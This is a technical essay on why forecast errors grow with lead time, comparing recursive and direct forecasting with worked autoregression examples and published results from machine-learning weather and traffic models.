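If a series is stationary, meaning its average, variability and correlations stay the same over time, the expected squared error of an optimal forecast can't fall as lead time rises. Patton and Timmermann (2012) use this result to test forecasters in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the 9:00 speed at 8:00 and again at 8:30. The forecaster can reissue the 8:00 forecast at 8:30, so the best forecast at 8:30 must be at least as good. It will be better if the last half hour brought any useful information. Even a perfect model's error therefore rises with lead time, so a rising error curve alone is not evidence of error accumulation.

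If the series is not stationary, expected error can fall as lead time grows, even for an optimal forecaster. A forecast issued at 7:00 covers the rush hour at a lead time of one hour and a quiet period, which may be easier to predict, at six hours. Patton and Timmermann give the example of US growth, which became much steadier around 1984, so a one-year forecast made in 1982 could have a larger expected error than a three-year forecast made at the same time. Comparing all lead times on the same target times avoids this problem.

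If the error still falls after that correction, the model is probably poor. In another of their examples, each value of a series depends on the previous two, with coefficients of 0.1 on the most recent and 0.8 on the one before. A forecaster who uses only the latest value has a squared error equal to 75% of the series' variance one step ahead. Two steps ahead, the error falls to 64% with a recursive forecast and 28% with a direct one. An optimal forecaster would have about 27% at both lead times. Patton and Timmermann caution that the rule ignores estimation error, so forecasts from a model fitted to limited data may violate it.

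For an optimal forecast of the mean, the squared error and the variance of the forecasts add up to the variance of the outcomes at every lead time. As the error grows, the forecasts must therefore vary less and move closer to the long-run average. Patton and Timmermann tested this on Federal Reserve forecasts from 1981 to 2000 and found that forecasts of the GDP deflator, a measure of inflation, varied more at longer lead times, the opposite of what the rule requires. The rule does not apply to single ensemble members, which should vary as much as real outcomes at every lead time.

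### One slightly wrong coefficient

A first-order autoregression, in which each value depends only on the previous one, shows how unavoidable and avoidable growth combine. Suppose a quantity, measured from its long-run average, follows

$$y_t=0.9\,y_{t-1}+w_t,$$

where the $w_t$ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The long-run variance of $y$ is $1/(1-0.9^2)=5.26$. The best forecast $h$ steps ahead is $0.9^h$ times the latest value, and its expected squared error is

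$$1+0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots+0.9^{2(h-1)} .$$

Suppose a fitted model has the right noise variance but a coefficient of 0.95. Its recursive forecast is $0.95^h$ times the latest value, so the wrong coefficient adds $5.26\,(0.95^h-0.9^h)^2$ to the expected squared error. The forecast's stated variance is the sum above with 0.95 in place of 0.9.

| Steps ahead | Unavoidable squared error | Model's squared error | Model's RMSE | Stated spread | Spread-error ratio |
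|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 2.55 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 5.19 | 2.28 | 2.69 | 1.18 |
| Very many | 5.26 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 3.20 | 1.40 |

The model's squared error rises by 4.18 between steps 1 and 12, but even a perfect model's would rise by 3.84. The wrong coefficient therefore accounts for only 8% of the growth.

Calibration worsens much more than RMSE. At step 12, the RMSE is 3.6% above the lowest possible value, but the spread is 18% too wide, and the 80% intervals cover 87% of outcomes. At very long lead times, the forecasts from both coefficients have returned to the long-run average, so the model's RMSE equals the perfect model's, but its spread is 40% too wide and its CRPS is 3.3% above the best value. A coefficient of 0.85 would instead make the spread about 16% too narrow at step 12.

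The variance rule makes the fault easy to detect. At step 12, the model's squared error and the variance of its forecasts add up to 6.73, which is 28% more than the variance of the outcomes.

Feeding predictions back is not harmful in itself. With the correct coefficient, the recursive forecast would be the optimal one.

### When errors shrink, add up or multiply

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, derive a general formula for how a recursive model carries errors forward. Let $g$ be the true dynamics, which turn the state $x_{t-1}$ into the next state $x_t$, and let $f$ be the model. The difference $\varepsilon(x)=f(x)-g(x)$ is the model's error over one step from a true state $x$. If $e_t$ is the error of the recursive forecast after $t$ steps, then for small errors

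$$e_t\approx(J_g+J_\varepsilon)\,e_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t .$$

The $J$ terms are Jacobians, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. For a single quantity, a Jacobian is a slope. $J_g$ measures how much the real system enlarges or shrinks a small difference, and $J_\varepsilon$ is how far the model's response differs from that. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is the new error the model would make even with a perfect input. In the autoregression, the two slopes are 0.9 and 0.05, which add to 0.95, so 95% of each error carries over to the next step.

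Applying the formula repeatedly, from a perfect start, gives

$$e_n\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\prod_{j=i}^{n-1}\big(J_g(x_j)+J_\varepsilon(x_j)\big)\Big)\varepsilon_i .$$

The final error is the sum of the one-step errors, each multiplied by the Jacobians of the steps after it. An error in the starting state would add one more term, multiplied by the Jacobians of every step.

The sum is easy to calculate for a single quantity and a constant multiplier. The table assumes each step adds a new error of typical size 1.

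| Multiplier | Same error each time, step 3 | Same error each time, step 12 | Independent errors, step 3 | Independent errors, step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 2.1 | 13.4 |

When the multiplier is below 1, the total error rises at first because each step adds a new error, then levels off because old errors fade. When the multiplier is 1, the errors add up. The total from a repeated bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. *Model error and sequential data assimilation* (2008) reaches a matching result for weather-type models, finding that at short lead times, squared error grows in proportion to time if the model's errors are random and to the square of time if they are systematic. When the multiplier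 is above 1, each error grows at every later step, and the earliest ones come to dominate.

Weather forecasters have long used continuous equations to describe error growth. In Leith's 1978 equation, the growth rate of squared error is a term proportional to the current squared error plus a constant for model error. This growth never levels off, so the equation suits only short lead times. In Lorenz's 1982 version, growth levels off, but the equation leaves out model error. *Forecast error growth* (2024) reports that a later version, which includes both model error and leveling off, closely fitted ECMWF forecasts out to 10 days.

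A real forecast has many variables, so some patterns of error can shrink while others grow. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) added small disturbances to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather. Disturbances designed to grow quickly did so from the start, but the model strongly damped random ones in its first step, and they took about four days to regain their original size.

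Inaccuracies in a model's dynamics can even slow the growth of forecast errors. In the atmosphere, very small differences grow extremely fast, and the smallest grow fastest, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reviews evidence that Pangu-Weather and other learned models do not reproduce this effect.

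Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the missing butterfly effect helps to explain why AI weather models are so accurate. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. In networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, errors grew at about one-eighth of the true system's rate. These networks forecast the slow variables about seven times as accurately as networks trained on the complete data. In the formula, $J_\varepsilon$ offset part of $J_g$. This offset helps a single forecast, but it may make an ensemble started from slightly different states spread out too slowly.

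### Inputs unlike the training data

Developers usually train a recursive model to predict one step ahead from real data, a practice called teacher forcing. In use, the model must work from its own output after the first step. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (2026) notes that one-step scores can miss the errors it causes. Yang and Xue (2026), in *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting*, say the problem is especially severe in turbulent or chaotic flows, where small biases in fine detail can make the whole simulation drift.

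Error from unfamiliar inputs is closely tied to error carried forward from earlier steps. $J_\varepsilon$ measures how the model's one-step error changes as its input moves away from the true state, so a model that is much less accurate when its inputs are slightly wrong multiplies the carried-forward error by more. The formula for small errors no longer applies once the inputs are far from anything in the training data.

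Regional climate modelling offers a fairly clean test of error feedback. A global simulation supplies the large-scale weather at every step, so the task gets no harder with lead time, and any steady rise in error must come from the model's errors feeding back into its input. In *Beyond Resolution* (2026), a teacher-forced model amplified its own errors when it ran on its own output. A version designed to work from noisy earlier fields had no substantial build-up of error, even in half-year runs. Teacher forcing does not always fail, though, as another group's teacher-forced model, which used daily data, remained stable.

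*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) estimates how much unfamiliar inputs matter by training networks on the same physical systems in different ways. Feeding a network its own outputs during training improved accuracy by 33% on average over one-step training. Also tracing each error back through earlier steps improved accuracy by a further 15%. Some of this gain could come from smoothing, since training over several steps with squared error can also reduce spread.

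### A weather model trained on its own output

Cai and Lin looked for all these effects in Aurora, a Microsoft weather model that they adapted to a region of East Asia around Taiwan and tested on weather from 2023. The MAE for temperature near the ground rose from 0.599°C at 6 hours to 2.609°C at 168 hours. Over the same lead times, the Fréchet distance, which measures how unrealistic the forecasts are, rose from 0.007 to 1.105. It compares the means and covariances of features that a network extracts from predicted and real weather maps, and is zero if these statistics match.

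The error and distance figures appear to come from different versions of the model. Elsewhere in the paper, 2.609°C is the error after Cai and Lin's remedy, and the original model's error at 168 hours is 3.029°C. The distance of 1.105 is from the original model. The mix-up doesn't change the direction of either trend, but it makes the figures unreliable for matching a particular distance to a particular error.

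Cai and Lin attribute the growth mainly to a feedback loop, in which errors make the next input less realistic and unrealistic inputs cause larger errors. The parallel rise in error and distance from real weather is weak evidence for this, because any two quantities that increase with lead time will be correlated. Forecasts can also become less realistic without feedback. A model that predicts each lead time directly and is trained on absolute error would produce smoother maps at longer lead times, and their distance from real weather would rise too.

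A small classifier trained to distinguish real maps from one-hour predictions was almost 100% accurate, even though the maps looked alike. The model's inputs therefore differ from its training data after a single step. But a classifier can detect differences too slight to affect the next forecast, so its accuracy does not measure how much the differences worsen the forecast.

The remedy, self-output fine-tuning, tests this more directly. A frozen copy of the model predicts one step ahead, and the model being trained must predict the following real state from that imperfect prediction. In *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022) had used a similar method, the "pushforward trick", for fluid-like flows. They ran the model for two steps and adjusted it only to reduce the error of the second.

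Cai and Lin compared their method with several others. The results below are for East Asia at 168 hours:

| Training | Temperature MAE (°C) | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| One step only | 3.03 | 1.105 |
| Two steps in sequence | 2.90 | 0.838 |
| Stored states from the model's own forecasts | 2.73 | 0.790 |
| Random noise added to real inputs | 2.69 | 0.886 |
| Self-output fine-tuning | 2.61 | 0.737 |

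Self-output fine-tuning lowered the temperature error by 13.9% and the distance by a third. Because the training pairs a forecast from one step earlier with the real outcome, it rewards some smoothing, as other multi-step training does. The lower distance suggests that smoothing does not fully explain the improvement. Adding random noise to the inputs lowered the error by 11%, so much of the benefit may come from general tolerance of imperfect inputs. In Europe, training on stored states did better than self-output fine-tuning, with a lower temperature error (4.57 against 4.76°C) and a lower distance.

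The clearest sign that errors accumulate comes from a version of Pangu-Weather that Cai and Lin trained from scratch on the East Asian data. Its temperature error at 168 hours averaged 29.4°C, far larger than the error from forecasting the seasonal average and too large for unavoidable uncertainty to explain. Fine-tuning reduced this average only to 27.9°C, although it cut the error at 850 hPa from 10.7 to 4.5°C.

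### Does a direct model isolate accumulation?

To separate accumulated error from the difficulty of the task, Cai and Lin also compared recursive Aurora forecasts with direct ones, which cover the whole lead time in a single step. Errors in the direct forecasts grew much more slowly for both temperature and the height of the 500 hPa level. Cai and Lin concluded that accumulated error is a primary cause of the decline in accuracy.

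Part of the gap between recursive and direct models comes from the direct model's greater smoothing rather than from accumulated error. A recursive model could reproduce the atmosphere perfectly but start from a very slightly wrong state. By the $\sqrt2$ result, its RMSE after a few weeks would be 41% higher than that of a direct model trained on squared error, even though its only error was in the starting state. For normally distributed outcomes, the same percentage applies to the MAE that Cai and Lin used.

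Comparing a direct forecast with the mean of a recursive ensemble would remove much of this difference. Scoring both as probabilistic forecasts on CRPS would also reduce it, if the direct model produced a distribution.

The direct model is also trained on a different task. Step length can matter a lot. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the official 24-hour and 1-hour Pangu-Weather networks recursively and found that forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. The networks differ not only because the 1-hour network feeds back its output 24 times as often, but also because small disturbances grew much faster in it, so changing the step had changed the error growth that the network learned.

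Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the faster error growth to the detail in the training data. They argue that shorter steps expose a network to fast, small-scale changes, and it then learns their rapid error growth. In their Lorenz 96 tests, networks trained only on the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with steps one-tenth as long, which suggests that the number of steps is not the main cause. If they are right, a direct model may do better partly because it never learned the fast changes.

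In their other comparison, Cai and Lin give the recursive model the true state at every step. This removes carried-forward errors and unfamiliar inputs, but it also removes most of the unavoidable uncertainty, because the model receives information that no forecaster would have when making the forecast. In the autoregression, the squared error with true inputs would stay at 1.01 at every step. By step 12, the squared error would be 4.18 higher if the model used its own predictions as inputs, and 92% of that gap would be unavoidable growth.

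Unavoidable error growth was probably large in Cai and Lin's test too, because their models took only regional maps as input. By the seventh day, much of the weather over the region would have come from outside it, and no model with the same inputs could have predicted it.

### The trade between recursive and direct forecasts

Direct forecasts avoid feedback, but they usually vary more from one training sample to another. In the autoregression, the true coefficient for a forecast 12 steps ahead is $0.9^{12}=0.28$. With 200 past values, standard large-sample formulas give a standard error of about 0.12 when the one-step coefficient is estimated and raised to the 12th power. Estimating the 12-step coefficient directly gives about 0.19, because the 12-step intervals overlap and provide less independent information. On average, estimation error adds about 0.07 to the recursive forecast's squared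 error and 0.18 to the direct forecast's.

This advantage depends on the one-step model having the right form. In Patton and Timmermann's example with a missing second lag, the direct forecast had less than half the squared error of the recursive one. Recursion has a further problem when the model is nonlinear, because applying the model to the mean input does not generally give the mean output. If a queue forms only when traffic exceeds a road's capacity, and the mean traffic forecast is just below capacity, a recursive model will predict no queue even if there is a substantial chance of one. A recursive ensemble can avoid this because each member goes through the steps separately.

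In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) challenge the usual view that recursive models have more bias and less variance than direct models. They split expected squared error into unavoidable noise, a structural gap (the error that remains in even the best version of a model because its form is wrong) and estimation variance. For linear models with two lags, they prove that for every two-step rule there is a one-step rule that reproduces it, and conclude that recursive and direct models have the same structural gap.

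But training on one-step error may not find that rule. In Patton and Timmermann's example, one-step training gives a coefficient of 0.5, whereas 0.92 would reproduce the direct two-step forecast, since $0.92^2\approx0.85$.

Repeating a simple nonlinear rule can produce a more complex one, so a recursive model may fit better than a direct model of the same size. Green and colleagues tested this with very small neural networks on ETTm1, a public dataset on electricity transformers, forecasting two steps ahead. Over 50 training runs, the recursive networks had lower error but varied more between runs, the reverse of the usual trade-off. The test was very short, and errors have more time to build up over a full forecast. In Green and colleagues' simulations, direct forecasts did better when measurements were noisy, while recursive forecasts did better when most of the noise came from the process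 itself.

*A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) found earlier comparisons of the two strategies inconclusive. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, still describe the results as mixed and recommend choosing between the strategies as part of model selection.

One compromise is to predict several steps at once before feeding anything back into the model, as Brandstetter and colleagues did. A traffic model that predicted 15 minutes at a time would need four rounds to cover an hour, instead of 12 with five-minute steps. Errors would have fewer chances to re-enter, and each quarter-hour would still depend on the one before.

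## Measuring how fast error grows and whether spread keeps pace

The most direct way to see error growth is to plot a score against lead time. Many papers report only an average over the whole horizon, which can hide a change in ranking. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SpecSTG*, tested six diffusion models on traffic flow and speed from two networks of Californian road sensors, PEMS04 and PEMS08. Each model forecast the next hour in five-minute steps and drew 100 samples. These are the RMSEs of two of the models for PEMS08 speeds:

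| Model | Average over the hour | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDI | 4.22 | 3.21 | 4.38 | 5.15 |
| TimeGrad | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.97 | 5.03 |

CSDI's average error is 15% lower than TimeGrad's, but TimeGrad is slightly better an hour ahead. Their CRPS curves also cross, with CSDI lower on average (0.0216 against 0.0267) but higher at 60 minutes (0.0277 against 0.0272).

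An average also gives most weight to the lead times with the largest errors. If error rises from zero in a straight line, the second half of the horizon supplies three-quarters of the total. In *Variational Streaming Flow*, Hsu, Gwak and colleagues (2026) forecast a double pendulum for 1,000 steps. An existing single-forecast model had an average CRPS of 2.12, against 0.25 for their probabilistic version of it. Judging by the averages alone, the existing model could have been poor throughout or failed late. The plotted curves show that it drifted steadily away from the true path.

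### Choosing a scale

Whether one model's error grows faster than another's can depend on how the analyst measures growth. Suppose that between 15 and 60 minutes ahead, model U's RMSE rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and model V's from 1.5 to 2.7. The table compares them by several measures. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the model's RMSE to that of a reference forecast. The two references are climatology, which has a constant RMSE of 3.0, and persistence, which repeats the latest reading and has an RMSE of 1.6 at 15 minutes and 3.2 at 60.

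| Measure | U | V | Which deteriorates faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.2 | V |
| Average slope per 10 minutes | 0.22 | 0.27 | V |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.8 | U |
| Skill against climatology | 0.67 to 0.33 | 0.50 to 0.10 | V |
| Skill against persistence | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.16 | U |
| Time until RMSE reaches 1.8 | 51 minutes | 26 minutes | V |

V's error grows by a larger amount but a smaller factor than U's. The change in skill against climatology ranks the two models the same way as the absolute increase in error, because climatology's RMSE is constant. Persistence's error doubles over the same period, as U's does, so U's skill relative to persistence is unchanged and V's improves.

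The times in the last row assume that RMSE rises in a straight line. They depend on the starting error as well as on growth, and V starts only 0.3 below the threshold. Timing both models over the same range of errors removes the effect of the starting error. U's RMSE takes 22.5 minutes to rise from 1.5 to 2.0, and V's takes about 19.

Differences suit users whose losses rise in proportion to the error, while ratios suit errors that multiply at every step. But a ratio can rise because the early forecast improved. If developers halved U's error at 15 minutes and left its 60-minute forecast alone, the ratio would rise from 2 to 4, although no forecast had become worse. Sensor noise can lower the ratio. If it adds 1 to U's squared error at both lead times, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.58, while the rise in squared error stays at 3. A claim that one model degrades faster than another should therefore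 include the scale used and the errors at both lead times.

### Saturation and growth equations

Error growth eventually slows because error has a limit. Once a forecast has lost all information about current conditions, its RMSE equals that of climatology if it is a conditional mean, and is $\sqrt2$ times as large if it is a single realistic run. A model that starts near this limit has little room to get worse, as in TimeGrad's flat curve. TimeGrad's RMSE on PEMS08 15 minutes ahead is already 74% of the standard deviation of the speeds (6.65), which is the RMSE of always forecasting the overall mean.

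Lorenz's 1982 equation for the error $e$ is

$$\frac{de}{dt}=a\,e\,(e_\infty-e).$$

Small errors grow exponentially, and growth stops when the error reaches $e_\infty$. Dalcher and Kalnay (1987), in *Error growth and predictability in operational ECMWF forecasts*, used the squared error $v$ instead and added a constant source of model error $s$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=(\alpha v+s)\Big(1-\frac{v}{v_\infty}\Big).$$

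Kalnay and Dalcher (1985) described fitting the growth rate, the model-error source and the saturation level to ECMWF forecasts, to see how each varied with the size of weather patterns.

An example in *Forecast error growth* has $\alpha=0.6$, $s=80$, $v_\infty=9000$ and a starting squared error of 30. With time in days and error in metres of pressure-level height, and without the random noise that the paper adds, the equation gives:

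| Lead time (days) | RMSE (m) | Added in the past two days | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | | |
| 2 | 19.9 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 60.3 | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 79.3 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 89.4 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

Measured by differences, growth speeds up until about day six and then slows. Measured by ratios, it slows from the start.

A fitted growth rate depends on whether the error is squared and on which equation is fitted. Small errors grow at half the rate of their squares (Peña, 2026, *When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?*). With a squared-error growth rate of $\alpha=0.6$ per day and no model error, squared error doubles in 1.2 days and RMSE in 2.3. *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* (2022) reports that Simmons and colleagues fitted Lorenz's equation to operational forecasts rather well, but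 with a smaller growth exponent than Dalcher and Kalnay's.

Model error is especially hard to separate from errors in the starting conditions. In the example above, a perfect model ($s=0$) with a starting RMSE of 12.8 m instead of 5.5 m would match the curve to within about 1 m from day four onwards. The two explanations can be told apart only in the first few days, when the result depends on how the analyst measures the true state. *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015) warns that separating the two kinds of error this way can be ambiguous and lead to wrong conclusions. The method also assumes that a perfect model's early errors grow exponentially, which may not be true of every chaotic system.

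A good fit also doesn't establish that all parts of the forecast lose accuracy together. Peña constructs two systems, each with a large-scale and a small-scale band of equal energy. The total error follows the same logistic curve in both systems. In the first, the two bands always have equal errors. In the second, when the total error is halfway to its limit, one band has reached 70% of its limit and the other only 30%.

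Growth equations can still be used to simulate forecasts of a chosen quality. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) uses a logistic curve to represent how weather forecasts lose accuracy before they reach a grid operator. The curve depends on the initial error and the lead time at which the forecast has lost almost all its value, for example when error reaches 95% of its climatological level.

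### How long a forecast stays useful

A threshold reduces the error curve to one number, such as "skilful for seven days", but that number depends heavily on the threshold. In the weather example, the RMSE of a single run levels off at 94.9 m. After 6.6 days it passes climatology's RMSE, which is 71% of that limit, and from then on forecasting the long-run average would give a lower RMSE. The run reaches 95% of its limit only after 10.3 days.

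The order of averaging also matters. *Forecast error growth* distinguishes the time at which the average error crosses a threshold from the average time at which individual forecasts cross it. Suppose all forecasts start with a squared error of 1 and the threshold is 8. In half of them, the squared error doubles every day and reaches the threshold after three days. In the others, it doubles every three days and reaches the threshold after nine. The average crossing time is six days, but the average squared error crosses after 3.8 days because the fast-growing errors dominate the average.

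### Growth in six traffic models

Each entry below gives the percentage rise in RMSE, MAE and CRPS, in that order, between lead times of 15 and 60 minutes, based on the traffic scores from Lin and colleagues. The published CRPS values are on a different scale from MAE, but a constant divisor does not change a percentage rise.

| Model | PEMS04 flow | PEMS08 flow | PEMS04 speed | PEMS08 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
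| TimeGrad | 17, 19, 19 | 24, 33, 36 | 13, 21, 22 | 2, 4, 4 |
| CSDI | 22, 24, 24 | 26, 27, 29 | 73, 67, 68 | 60, 64, 66 |
| GCRDD | 31, 34, 44 | 49, 55, 61 | 82, 72, 74 | 78, 72, 76 |
| DiffSTG | 23, 30, 32 | 37, 42, 43 | 77, 70, 65 | 51, 59, 63 |
| PriSTI | 11, 16, 16 | 22, 29, 28 | 69, 70, 66 | 72, 67, 70 |
| SpecSTG | 24, 21, 29 | 35, 36, 36 | 71, 65, 66 | 69, 67, 68 |

GCRDD, a recursive model, has the largest percentage rise in all 12 score columns. The other two recursive models, TimeGrad and SpecSTG, do not, so recursion alone does not explain it. TimeGrad has the smallest percentage rise in both speed tests because it starts with by far the highest RMSE.

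A growth rate can be misleading on its own. For PEMS04 flow, PriSTI's RMSE rises by 11% from 15 to 60 minutes and SpecSTG's by 24%, but at 60 minutes they are practically tied, at 37.31 and 37.29. SpecSTG's growth rate is higher only because its RMSE is 10% lower at 15 minutes.

The scale can also reverse a comparison, as it did for U and V. For PEMS08 flow, TimeGrad's RMSE rises more than CSDI's in absolute terms (7.34 vehicles against 6.19) but slightly less in percentage terms (24% against 26%).

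CRPS grew faster than RMSE for every model in the flow tests, but more slowly in eight of 12 cases in the speed tests. If errors were normal and every forecast had the right spread, CRPS and RMSE would grow by the same percentage. A gap may therefore mean that calibration is changing, but it could also come from the shape of the error distribution. For example, a few large misses already present at 15 minutes would make RMSE grow more slowly. MAE is less sensitive to such misses, and in the flow tests its growth was usually closer to that of CRPS.

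GCRDD's RMSE for PEMS04 flow is 31.94 at 15 minutes, 45.31 at 30 and 41.99 at 60, while its MAE and CRPS rise smoothly. The 30-minute value is probably a misprint. It does not affect the table, but it needs checking before anyone plots these curves because it would add a false peak.

### Seventy-one weather variables

Weather variables differ in how much their errors grow and in when that growth is fastest. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, ran a recursive weather model in six-hour steps out to 240 hours. They tested it on 2018 to 2022 and plotted the slope of RMSE against lead time for 71 variables (six surface or whole-column quantities, and five others at 13 pressure levels each). A falling slope means that error is still rising, but more slowly.

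For many variables, the slope dropped sharply during the first day. Errors in geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels, instead grew faster until the middle of the forecast, then more slowly. Even the two surface-pressure variables differed, with one slope levelling off after about four days and the other reaching a broad peak partway through the forecast.

Both kinds of curve can occur without any change in the model's behaviour. If each step adds an independent error, RMSE rises with the square root of lead time, fastest at the start. If a variable's initial error is tiny compared with its limit, the error can instead follow an S-shaped curve, as in the weather example, with growth speeding up before it slows. Kiefer and colleagues do not test these explanations, but they conclude that no single equation will fit all the variables equally well, and that pooling them can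 hide the ones that deteriorate most at long lead times.

Their results also show why a higher growth ratio need not mean a worse model. They compared models trained with different amounts of computing and fitted a power law to the pooled RMSE at each lead time. More computing lowered the error by a larger percentage at six hours than at 240 hours. A model trained with more computing would therefore tend to have a higher ratio of late error to early error, even though it was more accurate at every lead time.

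### Growth between slightly perturbed runs

A different kind of growth curve shows how far forecasts separate when one model is run several times from almost identical starting conditions. The calculation uses no observations, so it measures the model's sensitivity to its starting conditions, not its accuracy. A perfect model of a chaotic system would show a great deal of separation, while a model that always forecast climatology would show none.

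In Lorenz's 1982 method, the separation between forecasts estimates how error would grow if the model were perfect, and any faster growth in the actual error points to model error. *A note on atmospheric predictability* (Bengtsson and Hodges, 2006) applied the method to a later ECMWF model to estimate how much its skill could still improve, starting from two estimates of the initial error based on six-hour and 24-hour forecasts. The estimate of possible improvement would be too high if the model damped disturbances that grow in the real atmosphere.

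Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured both kinds of growth in their August 2026 tests of Pangu-Weather. They ran its four published networks, which have time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, without retraining. Forecasts started once a month in 2020 and 2021. For the separation test, they made 16 runs from each start, with initial disturbances of three sizes, the smallest a thousandth of the largest. They measured separation as the variance of the winds across the runs.

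The skilful lead time for 500 hPa height fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. This lead time is based on the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast and observed patterns of departure from climatology. A forecast is commonly considered skilful while this correlation is above 0.6.

The separation curves also changed. Small disturbances grew slowly in the 24-hour network, at a rate that did not depend on their size. They grew rapidly in the 1-hour network, and the smallest grew fastest, much as in ICON, a physics-based weather model. The extra variation appeared first in small weather patterns and then spread to larger ones.

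Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both changes to the fast, small-scale detail in hourly training data. They argue that a network trained at 24-hour intervals can still learn the average effect of that detail on large weather patterns. In their Lorenz 96 tests, networks with the same design and squared-error objective had slow or fast error growth depending on the data. They cite this as evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, that smoothing from the training objective caused the changes.

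Several caveats apply to the Pangu-Weather result:

- Nobody had reported running the 1-hour network continuously before. In an earlier study that used all four networks, the 24-hour one took the longest steps and the others only filled the hours between.
- Near the poles, the networks with short steps can produce unphysical weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore measured separation only between 60° south and 60° north, but they could not fully distinguish instability from learned dynamics.
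- At the smallest scales, the 1-hour runs ended up further apart than real weather states could be, another warning sign.
- Rounding errors in graphics processors can look like rapid growth. Lower numerical precision did increase the separation, so the main tests used higher precision. Runs with no initial disturbance stayed identical.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have reproduced the real butterfly effect, because even hourly data on Pangu-Weather's grid leave out much of the atmosphere's fine detail. The tests show that the 1-hour network is both less accurate and more sensitive, but not how much of the lost accuracy comes from that sensitivity and how much from the larger number of steps.

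### Spread by lead time

In a good ensemble, the spread of the members should grow as fast as the error of their mean. To check this, an analyst can plot CRPS, RMSE, spread and the spread-error ratio against lead time. CRPS usually rises with lead time even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the ratio helps show whether a growing mismatch between spread and error is adding to that rise.

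*Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) reports how spread, RMSE and CRPS change with lead time for a rainfall model that forecasts radar images up to 100 minutes ahead. On a US storm dataset, all three rose with lead time, but the spread-error ratio of the 16-member ensemble stayed at about 0.43. The ensemble was much too narrow from the start, but this did not worsen at longer lead times.

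If errors were normally distributed, a spread-error ratio of 0.43 would raise CRPS by about 11%. Rainfall is far from normally distributed, so this is only a rough guide. Sampling noise explains little of the shortfall, since even a perfect 16-member ensemble would have a ratio of 0.94 to 0.97, depending on how its variance is calculated. Bias may explain more. The rank histogram was U-shaped but higher on the right, so observed rainfall was more often above every member than below every member. Widening the ensemble would not correct a tendency to forecast too little rain.

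A recursive model's sampling method can make the ratio drift. After each step, SpecSTG feeds the mean of its samples back into the network, so all the samples for the next step start from the same history. In the earlier autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9 and the correct noise, this would not change the mean forecast or its RMSE, but the spread would stay at 1, the uncertainty of a single step, while the errors grew. The table compares this case with an ensemble whose ratio is always 0.43.

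| Steps ahead | RMSE | CRPS with the right spread | CRPS with a constant ratio of 0.43 | CRPS when the mean is fed back | Ratio when the mean is fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 0.45 |

With a constant ratio, CRPS grows by a factor of 2.20, the same as RMSE. When the mean is fed back, it grows by a factor of 2.42. By step 12, the two faulty ensembles have nearly the same CRPS, so only the earlier steps can be used to see that their faults developed differently.

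The published scores give no clear sign of such a drift in SpecSTG. For PEMS04 speeds, SpecSTG had the lowest RMSE at all three lead times but a higher average CRPS than GCRDD (0.0252 against 0.0245). Its ratio of CRPS to RMSE was 8% higher than GCRDD's at 15 minutes and 9% higher at 60, so the disadvantage was already present at 15 minutes and hardly grew. Lin and colleagues do not report spread, so it's unclear from the scores whether the distributions were too narrow.

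The ratio can drift upwards too, as it did in the earlier autoregression when the fitted coefficient was too high.

A constant ratio is easier to correct than a drifting one, which needs a different correction factor for each lead time. For the rainfall model, multiplying every member's distance from the mean by about 2.3 would bring the raw ratio to 1 at all lead times, apart from any effect of rainfall's lower limit of zero. In the mean-feedback example, a single factor of 1.88 would make the ratio exactly 1 when calculated from variances pooled over all 12 steps, but it would raise the CRPS of the one-step forecasts by 13% because their spread was already right.

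## Testing whether one forecaster's error grows faster than another's

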